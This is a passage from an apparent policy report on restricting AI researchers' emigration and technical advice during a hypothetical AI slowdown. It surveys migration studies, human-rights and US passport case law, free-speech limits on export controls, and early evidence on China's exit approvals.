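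The Russian atomic energy ministry did not let the researchers into its institutes, so the survey missed many of the people who worried Western governments most. Tikhonov (2001) reached such people in five closed nuclear cities and three missile enterprises. According to a summary by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2001), 25 per cent wanted to emigrate and 21 per cent said they would work in another country's military complex. The 21 per cent figure matches Ball and Gerber's, but Tikhonov's question was different, since "another country" could mean France as well as Iran.

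Ball and Gerber also asked about exit controls, and most respondents favoured limiting weapons researchers' right to work abroad. These were mostly people at civilian institutes, who could expect to lose little from such limits. Still, the result suggests that scientists may accept some restriction if it covers a small group and they think the danger is real.

### Chemists who fled Germany

Governments restrict departures because they expect the receiving country to gain. Two studies by economists measured that gain after a political upheaval sent many scientists abroad at once.

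From April 1933 the Nazi government dismissed Jewish scholars from German universities, and many of the chemists went to the United States. *German Jewish Émigrés and U.S. Invention* (Moser, Voena and Waldinger, 2013) examines whether Americans then invented more in the émigrés' fields. It compares patents by American inventors in those fields with patents by Americans in the fields of German chemists who had stayed behind. According to *Jews who fled Nazis revolutionized US science, Stanford economist says* (2014), the study covered 1920 to 1970 and used the patent histories of more than 500,000 inventors.

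NBER's *German-Jewish Émigrés and Innovation in the United States* (2014) finds that patenting rose by 31 per cent in the émigrés' fields and stayed high into the 1950s. Chemists may have chosen to emigrate when their field was about to boom in America anyway. To allow for this, Moser and colleagues repeated the analysis with the fields in which dismissed chemists had worked before 1933, whether or not they later reached the United States. The Nazis dismissed chemists for their ancestry or politics, so the dismissals did not depend on American demand. In this analysis too, the increase was substantial.

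The most useful finding for exit policy, from Moser, Voena and Waldinger's *German-Jewish Emigres and U.S. Invention*, is that the growth in invention came from new researchers who entered the émigrés' fields, not from higher output by Americans already there. The émigrés seem to have built up new groups of specialists around them. This fits what Collins saw in laser laboratories and the experience of Qian, who spent his first years back in China teaching people work that almost nobody there had done before.

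The study's best-known figure, 31 per cent, is easy to overgeneralize. The study measures patents, which suit chemistry well because chemists can patent most of what they invent. The Cato Institute's *German Jewish Émigrés and U.S. Invention*, a summary of the research, explains that this method would miss the émigré physicists on the Manhattan Project, whose work was often secret and rarely led to patents. The United States also had a large chemical industry that could use what the newcomers taught. The figure measures only the American gain, which may differ from Germany's loss.

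### Mathematicians who left the Soviet Union

George Borjas and Kirk Doran found much less benefit from a later wave of emigration. The Harvard Gazette's *After the Cold War* notes that Soviet and Western mathematicians seldom worked together before the Soviet Union collapsed. More than 1,000 Soviet mathematicians then emigrated, and about 30 per cent of them settled in the United States, according to NBER's *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* (2012). Soviet mathematicians had been strong in some areas, such as partial differential equations, and had done little in others. This unevenness let Borjas and Doran compare Americans who suddenly had new colleagues in their speciality with Americans who did not.

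Borjas and Doran found in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* that the first group became less productive. Its members were more likely to move to lower-ranked institutions or stop publishing, and less likely to write one of the highest-impact papers. The Soviet arrivals made up for the lost output, but there was no evidence that they greatly increased the total.

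The emigrants may still have had something to teach, because Borjas and Doran measured publications, citations and careers, and a new method can improve a field without increasing the number of papers. Universities had a limited number of posts for mathematicians, and top journals had limited space, so a newcomer who succeeded often displaced someone else. American chemical companies, by contrast, could hire more chemists whenever a new field looked profitable.

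Neither study covers a company that keeps its methods secret. But the difference between them suggests that an emigrant's value depends heavily on whether the host can hire people to learn from her. An AI company with spare chips and money for new staff is more like the chemical industry that received the German émigrés than a mathematics department with one vacancy.

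## The right to leave a country and its limits

Article 12 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, the main United Nations treaty on civil liberties, provides that everyone "shall be free to leave any country, including his own". More than 170 states have joined the covenant, including the United States, Britain and every member of the European Union. The Soviet Union ratified it in 1973 but kept refusing exit visas to scientists for about another fifteen years. China signed it in 1998 but has not ratified it, so China should avoid defeating the treaty's purpose but need not obey each article. AI researchers in China therefore cannot hold their government to Article 12.

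Every country limits the right to leave. Democracies routinely stop people on bail from going abroad, for example. It is much less clear whether they can stop someone because of what she knows if she has done nothing wrong.

### What Article 12 allows

Under Article 12, a state may restrict departures only to protect national security, public order, public health or morals, or the rights and freedoms of others. Protecting a company's commercial lead is not one of these grounds, though a government would probably describe a lead in AI as a matter of national security.

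The UN Human Rights Committee's *General Comment No. 27* (1999) explains how to apply these limits. The committee is the group of experts that monitors the covenant, and courts often follow its non-binding comments. Under the comment, the right to leave covers a weekend abroad as well as permanent emigration, and nobody has to give a reason for leaving. The right also includes obtaining a passport. Governments must protect people's movement from private interference too, so a state would still be responsible under Article 12 if it let employers hold their staff's passports.

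Any restriction must be based on a law that uses precise criteria and does not give officials "unfettered discretion". China's reported approval practice for AI staff would fail this test, because no published rule seems to set it out. Order No. 841 is public but does not define its main terms.

A restriction must also be necessary. The committee requires that it can achieve its purpose, that no less intrusive measure would do so, and that the burden is proportionate to the interest at stake. Officials and judges must apply these tests to the individual case, decide quickly and give reasons. They may not discriminate by race, political opinion, national origin or similar status.

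The committee's own example of a restriction that fails is barring someone from leaving "merely on the ground that he or she is the holder of 'State secrets'". It had already objected in 1992 to draft exit-visa clauses in Belarus for people who held state secrets, according to *Movement*, a collection of findings by UN committees. Because of the word "merely", however, a government could still argue that a particular person is about to hand over particular secrets.

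In a public emergency that threatens the life of the nation, a state may suspend Article 12 as far as the situation strictly requires. Ukraine did this after Russia's invasion in February 2022, when it barred most men aged 18 to 60 from leaving. To suspend the right for AI researchers, a government would have to show that AI development posed a comparable danger, probably before the danger had materialized.

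### Three Russian cases

The European Court of Human Rights enforces a nearly identical right under Protocol No. 4 to the European Convention on Human Rights. Britain has signed the protocol but never ratified it, so a researcher in London could not rely on it. Three of the court's cases concern Russians who had known state secrets. Under a 1996 law, Russia could refuse them a passport for foreign travel for up to five years after they last had access to top-secret information, and a commission could extend the restriction to ten years.

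Arkadiy Bartik began working in 1977 for Raduga, a state company that designed rocket and space devices. He handed back his classified papers in August 1996 and resigned a few days later. Early the next year he applied for a passport to visit his sick father in Germany. Officials refused to give him one until August 2001, five years after he returned the papers. He had also been unable to travel abroad while employed, so he could not leave the country for 24 years in total.

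In *Bartik v. Russia* (2006), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that the ban on Bartik leaving the country had a basis in Russian law and that national security was a legitimate aim. But it found no link between the ban and that aim. When Soviet officials read people's letters and supervised their contact with foreigners, a travel ban helped to keep secrets in the country. Once those controls had ended, Bartik could pass on a secret by post or to a visitor in Moscow. The Russian courts had checked only whether the information was still secret, not whether a visit to his father put it at risk or whether a milder measure would work. By the time the court awarded him €3,000, he was living in the United States.

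Sergey Soltysyak was a military officer at the Baikonur launch site in Kazakhstan, with access to the results of rocket tests. In 1999 he signed a contract accepting a temporary restriction on his right to travel, and received a 20 per cent pay rise. After he retired in 2004, officials refused him a passport until August 2009. The restriction could last no more than five years from when he last saw secret information, in December 2003, so the final eight months of the ban had no legal basis.

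In *Soltysyak v. Russia* (2011), the Russian government argued that foreign agents or terrorists might abduct the applicant. The European Court dismissed this as conjecture because nobody had assessed the risk to him personally. It repeated that he could transmit what he knew in ways "which did not require his presence abroad". His military rank and signed undertaking did not change the result.

*Berkovich and Others v. Russia* (2018) combined the complaints of ten men, most of whom had served in the army or the FSB, Russia's security service. Their travel bans ended about three to five years after they left their jobs. Gennadiy Berkovich had designed air-defence weapons, and his employer had sent him to France, China and Greece while he still had access to current secrets. After he resigned in 2004, he could not travel abroad until February 2009. The judges thought the earlier trips rather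 undermined the claim that Russia was worried about his safety.

The harshest of the ten cases involved Igor Boldyrev, a soldier whose elderly parents lived in Estonia. He visited them more than ten times during his service, but after it ended in 2007 the government barred him from travelling abroad until January 2012. A Moscow court held that his mother's poor health was "of no legal significance". She died in 2009, and he could not attend the funeral. Another applicant, a former FSB investigator, was banned from travelling until 2016 because he had seen a top-secret file on a theft of property inside Russia.

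The government argued that the men had agreed to the restrictions in their employment contracts. The European Court of Human Rights replied that they had no influence over the standard terms and would have lost their jobs without a clearance. Their pay rise was for handling secrets and stopped when they left, so it did not compensate them for the years they could not travel. Even consent would not have justified a ban that did not serve its purpose. By then, Russia was the only one of the Council of Europe's 47 members with such a ban, which it had promised in 1996 to abolish.

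These judgments are strong authority against stopping people from leaving because of a past clearance, but they leave room for an exit ban on AI researchers in two ways. First, all three concerned private travel. The court noted that Armenia, Azerbaijan and Ukraine restricted permanent emigration by people who had known secrets, but it did not rule on those laws. Second, the cases concerned information that a person could pass on in a phone call, such as launch data or the names of informants. A foreign lab gets much more of an engineer's tacit knowledge by hiring her than by calling her. A government could therefore plausibly show that an exit ban helps protect such knowledge, whereas Russia could not show that its bans protected the information in these cases.

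### Five American passport cases

The American cases grew out of the Cold War, when the State Department refused passports to suspected communists. Rockwell Kent, an artist, wanted to visit England and attend a peace meeting in Helsinki. Officials turned him down because of his politics and demanded a sworn statement on whether he had ever been a communist, which he refused to give. In *Kent v. Dulles* (1958), the U.S. Supreme Court held five to four that the right to travel is part of the "liberty" that the Fifth Amendment protects. The government could restrict it only with authority from Congress, and Congress had not authorised refusals based on a citizen's beliefs. The Court did not decide how far Congress could restrict travel, and its ruling did not cover wartime.

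The U.S. Supreme Court decided *Dayton v. Dulles* on the same day as *Kent* and on the same ground. It ruled for Weldon Dayton, a physicist whom the State Department had stopped from taking a research post in Bombay. Of the passport cases, his is the closest to that of an AI researcher with a job offer abroad, but the dispute was about his alleged communist associations, not his knowledge of physics.

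In *Aptheker v. Secretary of State* (1964), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down an act of Congress that made it a crime for members of registered communist organisations to apply for or use a passport. The Court found the ban far too broad because it took no account of what a member knew about the organisation, how active he was, where he wanted to go or why. The law would punish a member for going to Oxford to read rare manuscripts, but not for travelling to Canada to plot against the United States. The Court also found that Congress had "less drastic" ways to protect national security.

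In *Zemel v. Rusk* (1965), the Supreme Court upheld the government's decision to stop issuing passports valid for Cuba, which Louis Zemel wanted to visit as a tourist. It ruled this way because the restriction applied to all citizens for reasons of foreign policy and did not single anyone out for their beliefs. Congress narrowed this power in 1978. Unless another law authorises it, the State Department may now bar the use of American passports for travel to a country only in cases of war, armed hostilities or imminent danger to travellers.

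Philip Agee, who worked for the CIA until 1968, began a campaign in 1974 to expose its officers abroad, and he and his associates named hundreds of people. The State Department revoked his passport in December 1979, while he was living in West Germany. For the purposes of his lawsuit, Agee conceded that his activities were likely to cause serious damage to national security. In *Haig v. Agee* (1981), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the revocation by seven votes to two. It treated a passport as a kind of "letter of introduction" from the government and held that the right to carry one comes second to national security. Agee was entitled to a statement of reasons and a prompt hearing, but the government could revoke the passport before holding the hearing.

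The government can therefore act against a person whose activities abroad are seriously harmful, and in some circumstances it can bar everyone from traveling to a particular destination. It cannot easily bar a whole group from traveling without considering what each member is likely to do. None of the five cases decides whether Congress could stop a citizen from leaving because of her technical skill. More recent decisions suggest that judges might be lenient toward such a restriction. Since 2015, federal law has let the State Department revoke the passports of people with large unpaid tax debts. A federal appeals court upheld that law in 2021, asking only whether it was a rational way to collect taxes.

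### Departure controls for citizens and foreigners

American law also restricts leaving the country. 8 U.S.C. § 1185 makes it unlawful for citizens to leave without a valid American passport, subject to exceptions, and for non-citizens to leave except under rules the President prescribes. The law, passed in 1952, originally applied only during a war or a proclaimed emergency. Congress removed that condition in 1978, so the controls now apply in peacetime unless the President orders otherwise.

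To stop a citizen from leaving, the government must therefore refuse or revoke her passport, but it can stop a non-citizen directly. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Controls of Aliens Departing from the United States; Electronic Visa Update System* requires officers to stop any non-citizen, including a permanent resident, whose departure would be "prejudicial to the interests of the United States". One ground covers people who have defence information and seem likely to disclose it. Another covers anyone whose "technical or scientific training and knowledge" an enemy or potential enemy might use to defeat American or allied military operations. A final ground covers circumstances "of a similar character".

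The officer must give the person a written order, which becomes final after 15 days unless she asks for a hearing. She can bring a lawyer at her own expense and question witnesses, but the government may rely on evidence it keeps secret from her. A senior immigration official makes the decision, and the rules allow no appeal within the agency. She could still ask a federal court to intervene.

A rule much like this one kept Qian Xuesen in California in the 1950s. The State Department has a parallel version, *Control of Aliens Departing from the United States* in the Code of Federal Regulations, which dates from 1957. Both this rule and the State Department's were in force in July 2026, although they give powers to officers of the Immigration and Naturalization Service, which closed in 2003, and still mention travel from the Panama Canal Zone.

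Officials seldom seem to use these powers. In the early 1980s they issued a departure order to stop Walter Polovchak's parents from taking him back to Soviet Ukraine against his will, but no recent order against a scientist is publicly known. TRAC, which compiles federal court data, lists six prosecutions and five convictions in fiscal year 2026 under the U.S. Code's *Travel control of citizens and aliens* (2009), but doesn't separate people who left from people who entered. Prosecutions are an imperfect measure, since an officer can turn someone back at the airport without charging her. An administration that wanted to keep a Chinese AI researcher from leaving could still try to use the scientific-knowledge ground without asking Congress.

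### Five hundred lab employees

Suppose a democracy has joined an AI slowdown, and some staff at its leading lab want to continue their work in a country that has not. The democracy's parliament bars 500 of the lab's employees from emigrating for twelve months, though they may still take holidays and attend conferences abroad.

The government could make a respectable case for the ban. The law is clear and has an end date, and the government wants to protect the public from a danger that may be irreversible. The ban lasts twelve months, a fifth as long as Bartik's. It covers 500 people who were working on the dangerous technology until recently, whereas the Russian applicants argued that their country's rule affected hundreds of thousands. An engineer's skill is also far more useful to a foreign lab if she works there in person. Punishing her afterwards would be a poor substitute for the ban,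 because her own country's courts have little power over her once she has settled abroad.

The employees would answer that they have committed no offence and that the work they want to do is legal where they are going. Anyone willing to break the ban could also fly out on holiday and not return. If the government banned holidays abroad too, its rule would be very close to the one Russia defended three times and lost. The ban also would not prevent an employee from advising a foreign lab by video call. To stop that, the government would need a rule against the work itself, and free-speech law may limit how far it can control technical conversation. Temporary controls can also outlast their purpose, as America's wartime passport requirement did.

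A blanket ban on all 500 people on the list would be quick to apply and would leave officials little scope to favour friends or punish critics. But the list would probably include both a research leader who knows the full recipe for the next model and someone who mainly maintains the payroll software. The ban would treat them alike, whether they planned to join a rival lab or care for a parent abroad. The European Court would very probably reject it. An American court might too, following *Aptheker*, though the government could reply that working at a lab deserves less protection than party membership because it is not a political belief.

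The government would have a much better chance with individual orders. An official would have to satisfy a judge that a particular employee knows methods the slowdown covers, that she is likely to use them at a lab outside the slowdown, and that no milder measure would stop her. A signed employment contract with such a lab would be good evidence. The judge could let her travel abroad for a funeral and could end the order early if her knowledge went out of date. If 30 of the 500 tried to leave, the courts could manage 30 cases. *Haig v. Agee* suggests that in the United States the hearing could even come after the order, if it were held soon enough.

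Individual orders work less well against people who hide their plans. An employee who tells nobody about her new job and books a return ticket gives officials nothing to show a judge. Judges also tend to defer to the government on national security, especially when some of the evidence is secret, so judicial review may protect employees less than it appears to.

In the United States, officials could already order an AI lab's foreign staff not to leave the country. The scientific-knowledge ground for these orders might cover a Chinese citizen returning to Beijing, but it fits a move to London badly because Britain is not a potential enemy. Stopping American citizens who had done nothing harmful abroad would probably require a new law. Until then, a permanent resident who had lived in California for fifteen years could face an order while a citizen colleague with the same knowledge could leave.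 That difference is difficult to defend as a way of protecting knowledge, and the order would also prevent the foreign employee from returning to his own country.

The third option is to make the restriction a condition of employment. Defenders can point out that adults already accept similar limits, such as the CIA's lifelong duty of secrecy and Google DeepMind's year-long non-competes. A sought-after AI researcher also has much more bargaining power than a Russian army officer. A fair contract would state the exact length of the restriction, pay her separately for that period and leave her free to choose a comparable job without it. Employees told to sign or lose their jobs after the slowdown has begun would have no more real choice than Soltysyak did.

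Even a freely signed contract would not by itself allow border officers to stop anyone, and in Europe it could not justify an exit ban that failed to serve its purpose. A lab could instead pay departing staff their full salary for a year in return for not joining a competitor, although California would have to change its law to enforce such an agreement. This would achieve much of what the government wants while leaving employees free to live wherever they like. It would also weaken the case for the other two measures, because a government that can rely on it will struggle to show that an exit ban is the least intrusive option.

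## Free speech as a limit on controlling knowledge

To stop an engineer from advising a foreign lab by video call, a government has to control what she tells people. In the United States, such a rule can violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech, which covers technical explanation as well as political argument. In *Constitutionality of Proposed Revisions of the Export Administration Regulations* (1981), the U.S. Department of Justice acknowledged that no court had held that technical and scientific material of the kind the Bureau of Industry and Security licenses deserves less than full protection.

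American courts are hardest on prior restraints, meaning court orders or licensing rules that stop people from speaking until an official agrees. They presume such restraints invalid and allow them only to prevent grave and immediate harm. A law that punishes people for what they said is content-based and usually has to pass strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show that the law serves a compelling interest and restricts no more speech than necessary. Courts are more lenient when a law targets conduct and limits speech only incidentally. They then apply intermediate scrutiny, which requires an important government interest and a reasonably close fit between the law and that interest. Speech that is part of a crime, such as telling an accomplice how to open a bank's safe, gets no protection.

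Lawyers can describe an export licence for know-how as a prior restraint on speech or as a regulation of conduct, and the choice often decides the case.

### The hydrogen bomb article

In February 1979 *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin, sent the Department of Energy an article by the freelance writer Howard Morland explaining how a hydrogen bomb works, and asked it to check the technical details. Officials replied that much of the article was Restricted Data under the Atomic Energy Act, and offered to help rewrite those parts. The magazine refused, and the government sued.

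On 26 March 1979, Judge Robert Warren of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin issued a preliminary injunction against publication in *United States v. Progressive, Inc*. He wrote that the article was probably not a do-it-yourself guide, since building the bomb takes a large industry and many skilled scientists, but that it could help a medium-sized country move faster by giving it "a ticket to by-pass blind alleys". A recruit who remembers which experiments failed gives a lab much the same advantage.

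Warren reasoned that a later court could correct a wrongful injunction, but a nuclear war would be irreversible. He also distinguished the case from that of the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War that the Supreme Court had refused to stop newspapers from publishing in 1971. Those documents were historical, and no specific statute forbade publishing them.

In September a Wisconsin newspaper printed a letter containing much of the same information, and the government dropped the case, so the appeals court never decided whether the Atomic Energy Act can silence someone who never had access to secrets. *The H-Bomb Case* reports that the restraint lasted six months and nineteen days. The magazine ran the article that November, according to Middle Tennessee State University's *United States v. Progressive Inc*.

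Other judges may find Warren's reasoning persuasive, but they don't have to follow it. The government would also find it harder to get the same result for an AI training method, because Congress has passed no equivalent of the Atomic Energy Act for AI and the harm from one method is harder to prove.

### Source code as speech

In the 1990s, American export rules required a licence to post encryption software on the internet. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, wanted to publish the source code of an encryption program he had written. In *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999), a divided panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, held the rules unconstitutional. The majority treated source code as expression because cryptographers used it to state their ideas precisely and let colleagues check them. The rules required cryptographers to get permission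 before publishing, gave officials almost unlimited discretion, and lacked the safeguards that courts require of any licensing scheme for speech: a short deadline for decisions, prompt review by a judge, and a duty on the government to go to court and justify a refusal.

*Constitutionality Under the First Amendment of ITAR Restrictions on Public Cryptography*, a 1978 opinion from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, had already found the arms-export version of the licence unconstitutional because it lacked such safeguards. The defect could return if BIS required licences for explanations of AI methods, because the 2018 export-control statute exempts BIS's decisions from most of the judicial review that ordinarily applies to agencies.

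The Ninth Circuit's opinion in Bernstein's favor binds no court, even in California, because the court withdrew it on 30 September 1999 so that a larger panel could rehear the case. The government relaxed the encryption rules a few months later, and the rehearing never took place. In 2003 a judge dismissed what remained of the suit because Bernstein faced no concrete threat of enforcement.

The other encryption ruling, *Junger v. Daley* (2000), still binds federal courts in Ohio, Michigan, Kentucky and Tennessee. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption source code on his website to show students how computers work. The Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas, much as musicians use a score. But the court chose intermediate scrutiny and sent the case back without deciding whether the licence requirement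 was valid.

People often quote these cases for the slogan that "code is speech", but treating code as speech may not protect it from regulation. In a third appeals case, in 2001, the Second Circuit agreed that code for unlocking DVDs was speech but upheld a law against distributing it, because the law targeted what the code made a computer do.

### Files for printing guns

Defense Distributed, a Texas company, publishes computer files for making guns with a 3D printer. In 2013 the State Department, citing arms-export rules, told it to take them down. The company sued, and the government settled in 2018, but several states went to court to keep the files offline. New Jersey also made it a crime to give code for 3D-printing guns to anyone in the state except licensed manufacturers.

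In *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026), the Third Circuit judges unanimously rejected the company's argument that the First Amendment covers all code. They held that the amendment does not protect code with a purely functional use, and that a person who claims protection must show that the restricted use of the code communicates ideas. They said a court should consider whether people can read the code, who sends it to whom, and what the recipient does with it. The judges rejected Junger's comparison with music because nobody can use a score for a purely mechanical task. They did not decide whether the gun files were protected, because the company had not explained what each one did and had declined a chance to amend its complaint.

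Defense Distributed has asked the Supreme Court to take the case, arguing in its petition that the appeals courts now disagree about when the First Amendment covers code (Defense Distributed, 2026). New Jersey filed its opposition on 25 November 2026, so the justices may soon decide whether to hear the case (U.S. Supreme Court docket, *Defense Distributed v. Davenport*, 2026).

### Model weights and outputs

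No appeals court has decided whether model weights are speech. In a comment to the Commerce Department, the Center for Democracy and Technology, Mozilla and others warned that courts might find First Amendment problems with export controls on publishing weights. Lawfare published a reply arguing that there is no general right to distribute weights. *Securing the Weights* (Trevino and Nikolich, 2026) addresses the same question.

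The encryption cases apply poorly to model weights because people can't read weights the way they read source code. But researchers do study open weights to learn how models work. Under the Third Circuit's test, a company that published weights for that purpose would have a better free speech claim than one that sent them to a customer to run.

A few lower courts have faced related questions. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) criticises an early ruling in which a judge complained that an AI company had failed to explain why "words strung together by an LLM are speech". That dispute concerned a chatbot's output, so it matters less for know-how controls, which restrict what engineers, who are plainly people speaking, can explain about training methods.

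The Commerce Department's brief controls on two Anthropic models in June 2026 led to a more relevant lawsuit. According to *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, the company Legion Legaltech argued that the models and their answers were "informational materials". American sanctions law exempts such materials, but the export-control statute does not, so the argument may not help against the department's controls. The department lifted them a week after the company sued, which may leave the court with nothing to decide. EFF, a digital-rights group that backed Bernstein in the 1990s, argues that restricting access to AI models raises the same speech concerns as restricting encryption did.

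### Four things an engineer might do

Suppose BIS listed a method for stabilising large training runs and abolished its exemption for published work. An engineer who knew the method would then need a licence to share it with foreigners, whether by publishing it, teaching it, giving private advice or handing over code.

If the researcher worked out the method herself and wants to publish it, the licence requirement is a prior restraint of the kind courts dislike most. BIS would have to show that publishing this one method was likely to cause grave and immediate harm, which would be hard when a lab in Beijing might publish something similar the following month. The government would probably lose, though it would have a better chance if she had signed a secrecy agreement like Frank Snepp's.

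Teaching the method in a university seminar gets nearly as much protection. In a 1981 opinion, the Justice Department doubted that courts would make a professor get a licence before telling foreign students something that might help them overhaul certain computer chips. It also thought the government had much broader power to punish harmful disclosures afterwards, for instance when the speaker knew they were likely to damage national security, than to require a licence in advance. A teacher knows more about her audience than an author does, so BIS could write a narrower rule against training, say, a foreign army's engineers. The question seldom arises at present because the fundamental research exclusion and the exemption for catalogued courses cover most such teaching.

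The government's position is much stronger if a researcher privately advises one foreign company. Its best precedent is *United States v. Edler Industries* (1978), in which an American aerospace firm gave a French company technical help after the State Department had refused the American firm a licence. The Ninth Circuit read the arms-export law as a control on "the conduct of assisting foreign enterprises" to obtain military equipment and expertise, and found no unconstitutional prior restraint. But it ordered a new trial because the prosecution had to show that the firm knew or had reason to know of the prohibited use.

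The U.S. Department of Justice's *Constitutionality of the Proposed Revision of the International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (1981) built on that ruling. It compared the adviser to a conspirator who tells a bank robber what he needs to know. Someone who agrees to help a foreign company has joined its project, and her advice is part of the work. But requiring a licence would be presumptively unconstitutional, according to the opinion, for a speaker who has no connection to any foreign company and merely has reason to think that a listener may take the information abroad. The government also has practical reasons to focus on private advice. It can identify the recipient and ask what the company plans to build, and banning the advice takes nothing away from public debate.

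Her lawyer would reply that she only explained something, and that an explanation that counts as speech in a lecture hall is still speech when she charges for it. The Supreme Court strengthened this argument on 31 March 2026 in *Chiles v. Salazar*, a case about a Colorado law that barred licensed counsellors from trying to change a child's sexual orientation or gender identity. Colorado said that it was regulating only "conduct" or "treatment", as Religion Clause's *Supreme Court Strikes Down Most Applications of Conversion Therapy Ban* (2026) records, and the lower courts had agreed. The justices ruled eight to one that the law, applied to a counsellor who only talked to her clients, regulated speech and required strict scrutiny. According to SCOTUSblog, the majority stressed that Colorado had restricted one viewpoint. A rule on training methods would restrict a subject regardless of viewpoint,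 so the government could still argue that *Chiles* does not decide the case.

Each side can cite *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010). A federal statute makes it a crime to provide "material support", including training and expert advice, to foreign groups that the government has designated as terrorist. An American human-rights organisation wanted to teach members of the Kurdistan Workers' Party to use international law to settle disputes peacefully. The Supreme Court rejected the government's argument that the statute regulated conduct, because the organisation would break the law only by communicating something, and whether it did so depended on what it said. The statute forbade passing on a "specific skill", for example, but not general conversation. The Court therefore applied a more demanding test than intermediate scrutiny.

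The government still won, six votes to three. The majority deferred to Congress and the State Department, which had concluded that even peaceful help frees up a terrorist group's resources and makes the group look legitimate. The majority also stressed that people could still say whatever they liked about the group independently, since the law criminalised only help given to the group or in coordination with it.

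After *Humanitarian Law Project*, BIS can't avoid a First Amendment challenge to a ban on private AI advice by calling the advice "conduct". But it could still win if it showed that the particular recipient was dangerous. A ban on advising named military laboratories would probably survive. A ban on advising any foreign AI company would be much more doubtful, because it would cover firms very unlike a designated terrorist group, such as a London company that builds shopping assistants. The statute in that case also punished people after they acted, whereas BIS would require them to get permission first.

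The engineer's position is weakest if she hands her employer's code to a foreign company. The code belongs to someone else, and the law against stealing trade secrets applies whatever ideas the secrets express. The recipient can also run the code without learning anything from it, so it looks more like equipment than explanation. In 2012 the Ninth Circuit rejected the free-speech defence of Chi Mak, an engineer who had tried to get technical data on naval systems to China, and upheld his conviction. The government would not need a new AI rule to prosecute her for handing over the code, as Linwei Ding's conviction for taking Google's files showed.

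Free-speech law thus leaves the government more room to control private advice than publication. This helps it control tacit knowledge, which is hard to write down, but helps less with a secret that could be published on a single page.

### Europe's licences for technical assistance

European human-rights law leaves more room for licensing speech. Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects free expression but lets states restrict it when necessary for national security or to protect confidential information. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights specifically guarantees academic freedom, which governments may limit if the limit is proportionate.

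The EU's 2021 regulation on exports of dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses, explicitly covers spoken advice. Its definition of technical assistance includes instruction, training and help given by telephone. A provider needs a licence if the assistance relates to a listed item and the authorities have told her that the item may be intended for weapons of mass destruction or certain military uses. The regulation exempts information in the public domain and basic scientific research, which it defines as work not primarily directed towards a practical aim. Much AI research has a practical aim, so if the EU listed a training method, a university researcher could not assume the basic research exemption covered her work.

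In 2012 the Dutch government required the virologist Ron Fouchier to get an export licence before sending an American journal his study of how bird flu could become able to spread through the air between mammals. He applied under protest and received the licence. A Dutch court upheld the requirement in 2013, reasoning that his work had a practical purpose and so was not basic research. An appeals court set that judgment aside in 2015 on procedural grounds, without deciding whether the state may demand an export licence for a scientific paper.

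## What the controls cost the countries that use them

Controls on know-how can drive away researchers who already work under them and deter others from coming. Ron Fouchier got his export licence, but a virologist who expects to need one for every paper may prefer to work in another country. Migration figures include researchers who leave, but nobody counts those who turn down a job after reading about an exit ban.

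### The value of being able to leave

A researcher who takes a job abroad accepts some risk that it will go badly. The company may fail, or her children may be unhappy at school. She would lose perhaps a year if she could then leave, but she could lose much more in a country whose government can stop her from leaving.

Suppose a Chinese researcher in Toronto has an offer from a lab in Hangzhou and scores the possible outcomes in points. She thinks the move has a 75% chance of going well, which would be worth 20 points more to her than staying in Toronto. A bad outcome would lose her 10 points if she could return after a year, but 80 if she could not. If she can return, the offer is worth 0.75 × 20 − 0.25 × 10 = 12.5 points, so she accepts. If she cannot, it is worth 0.75 × 20 − 0.25 × 80 = −5 points, so she stays in Toronto and the lab loses a recruit, even though the job is the same.

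These numbers are invented. The exit rule would hardly matter to someone who is certain she wants to settle in China. It mainly deters people who are unsure, such as foreigners and Chinese researchers with families overseas. It also gives an engineer in China a reason to leave before officials decide that her work is important, and gives a founder a similar reason to set up in Singapore before his product succeeds.

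### Arrivals in China

There is no clear sign yet that China's travel approvals have reduced recruitment. The Carnegie Endowment figures on where top AI researchers work are for 2025, before Bloomberg reported the wider approvals in May 2026. The rise in the share of Chinese graduates who stay in China is therefore almost no evidence of how those approvals affect recruitment.

Reports from 2026 describe researchers still moving to China. Liu wrote in *The returnees* (June 2026) that a growing number of AI researchers were going back. The South China Morning Post's *10 scientists and experts who have left US and UK for China* (July 2026) included a Nobel laureate. Times Higher Education's *Top scientists lead growing exodus of Chinese academics from US* (2026) counted more than a dozen very prominent Chinese scientists who had left American posts for China that year. An earlier CNN tally by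 McCarthy, Jiang and Xiong found that at least 85 scientists had moved from the United States to Chinese institutions since the start of 2024, including more than half a dozen AI experts.

We can't tell from such lists how many others stayed away. The people on them are also mostly academics, while the new approvals reportedly cover people at private AI companies. But China had held many academics' passports for years, so at least some of these scientists probably knew they might need permission to travel and moved there anyway. A well-funded laboratory may matter more to them than easy travel. American policy at the time was also giving them reasons to leave the United States.

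The warnings of serious damage are predictions. *China's New Exit Controls On Tech Talent And Capital Rattle Global Firms* (Prior, 2026) relays two of them from the German broadcaster DW. Henry Gao, a law professor in Singapore, expects the controls to erode confidence and speed up capital flight. Alicia Garcia-Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, thinks that restricting skilled workers will do more harm than restricting money: "You cannot easily replace a process engineer who cannot board a plane". That engineer can still work for her employer in China, so the first companies to suffer would probably be Chinese ones that need to send staff to factories and offices abroad.

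Manus, the start-up that Meta tried to buy, is the best-known case of founders who relocated early. According to Prior, it moved its headquarters to Singapore partly to avoid American investment restrictions and partly to reach customers worldwide. The move is therefore poor evidence that Chinese exit controls drive founders away. Manus's founders were reportedly barred from travelling, and other founders could conclude from this that they should move sooner and take their families, or that moving the company offers little protection.

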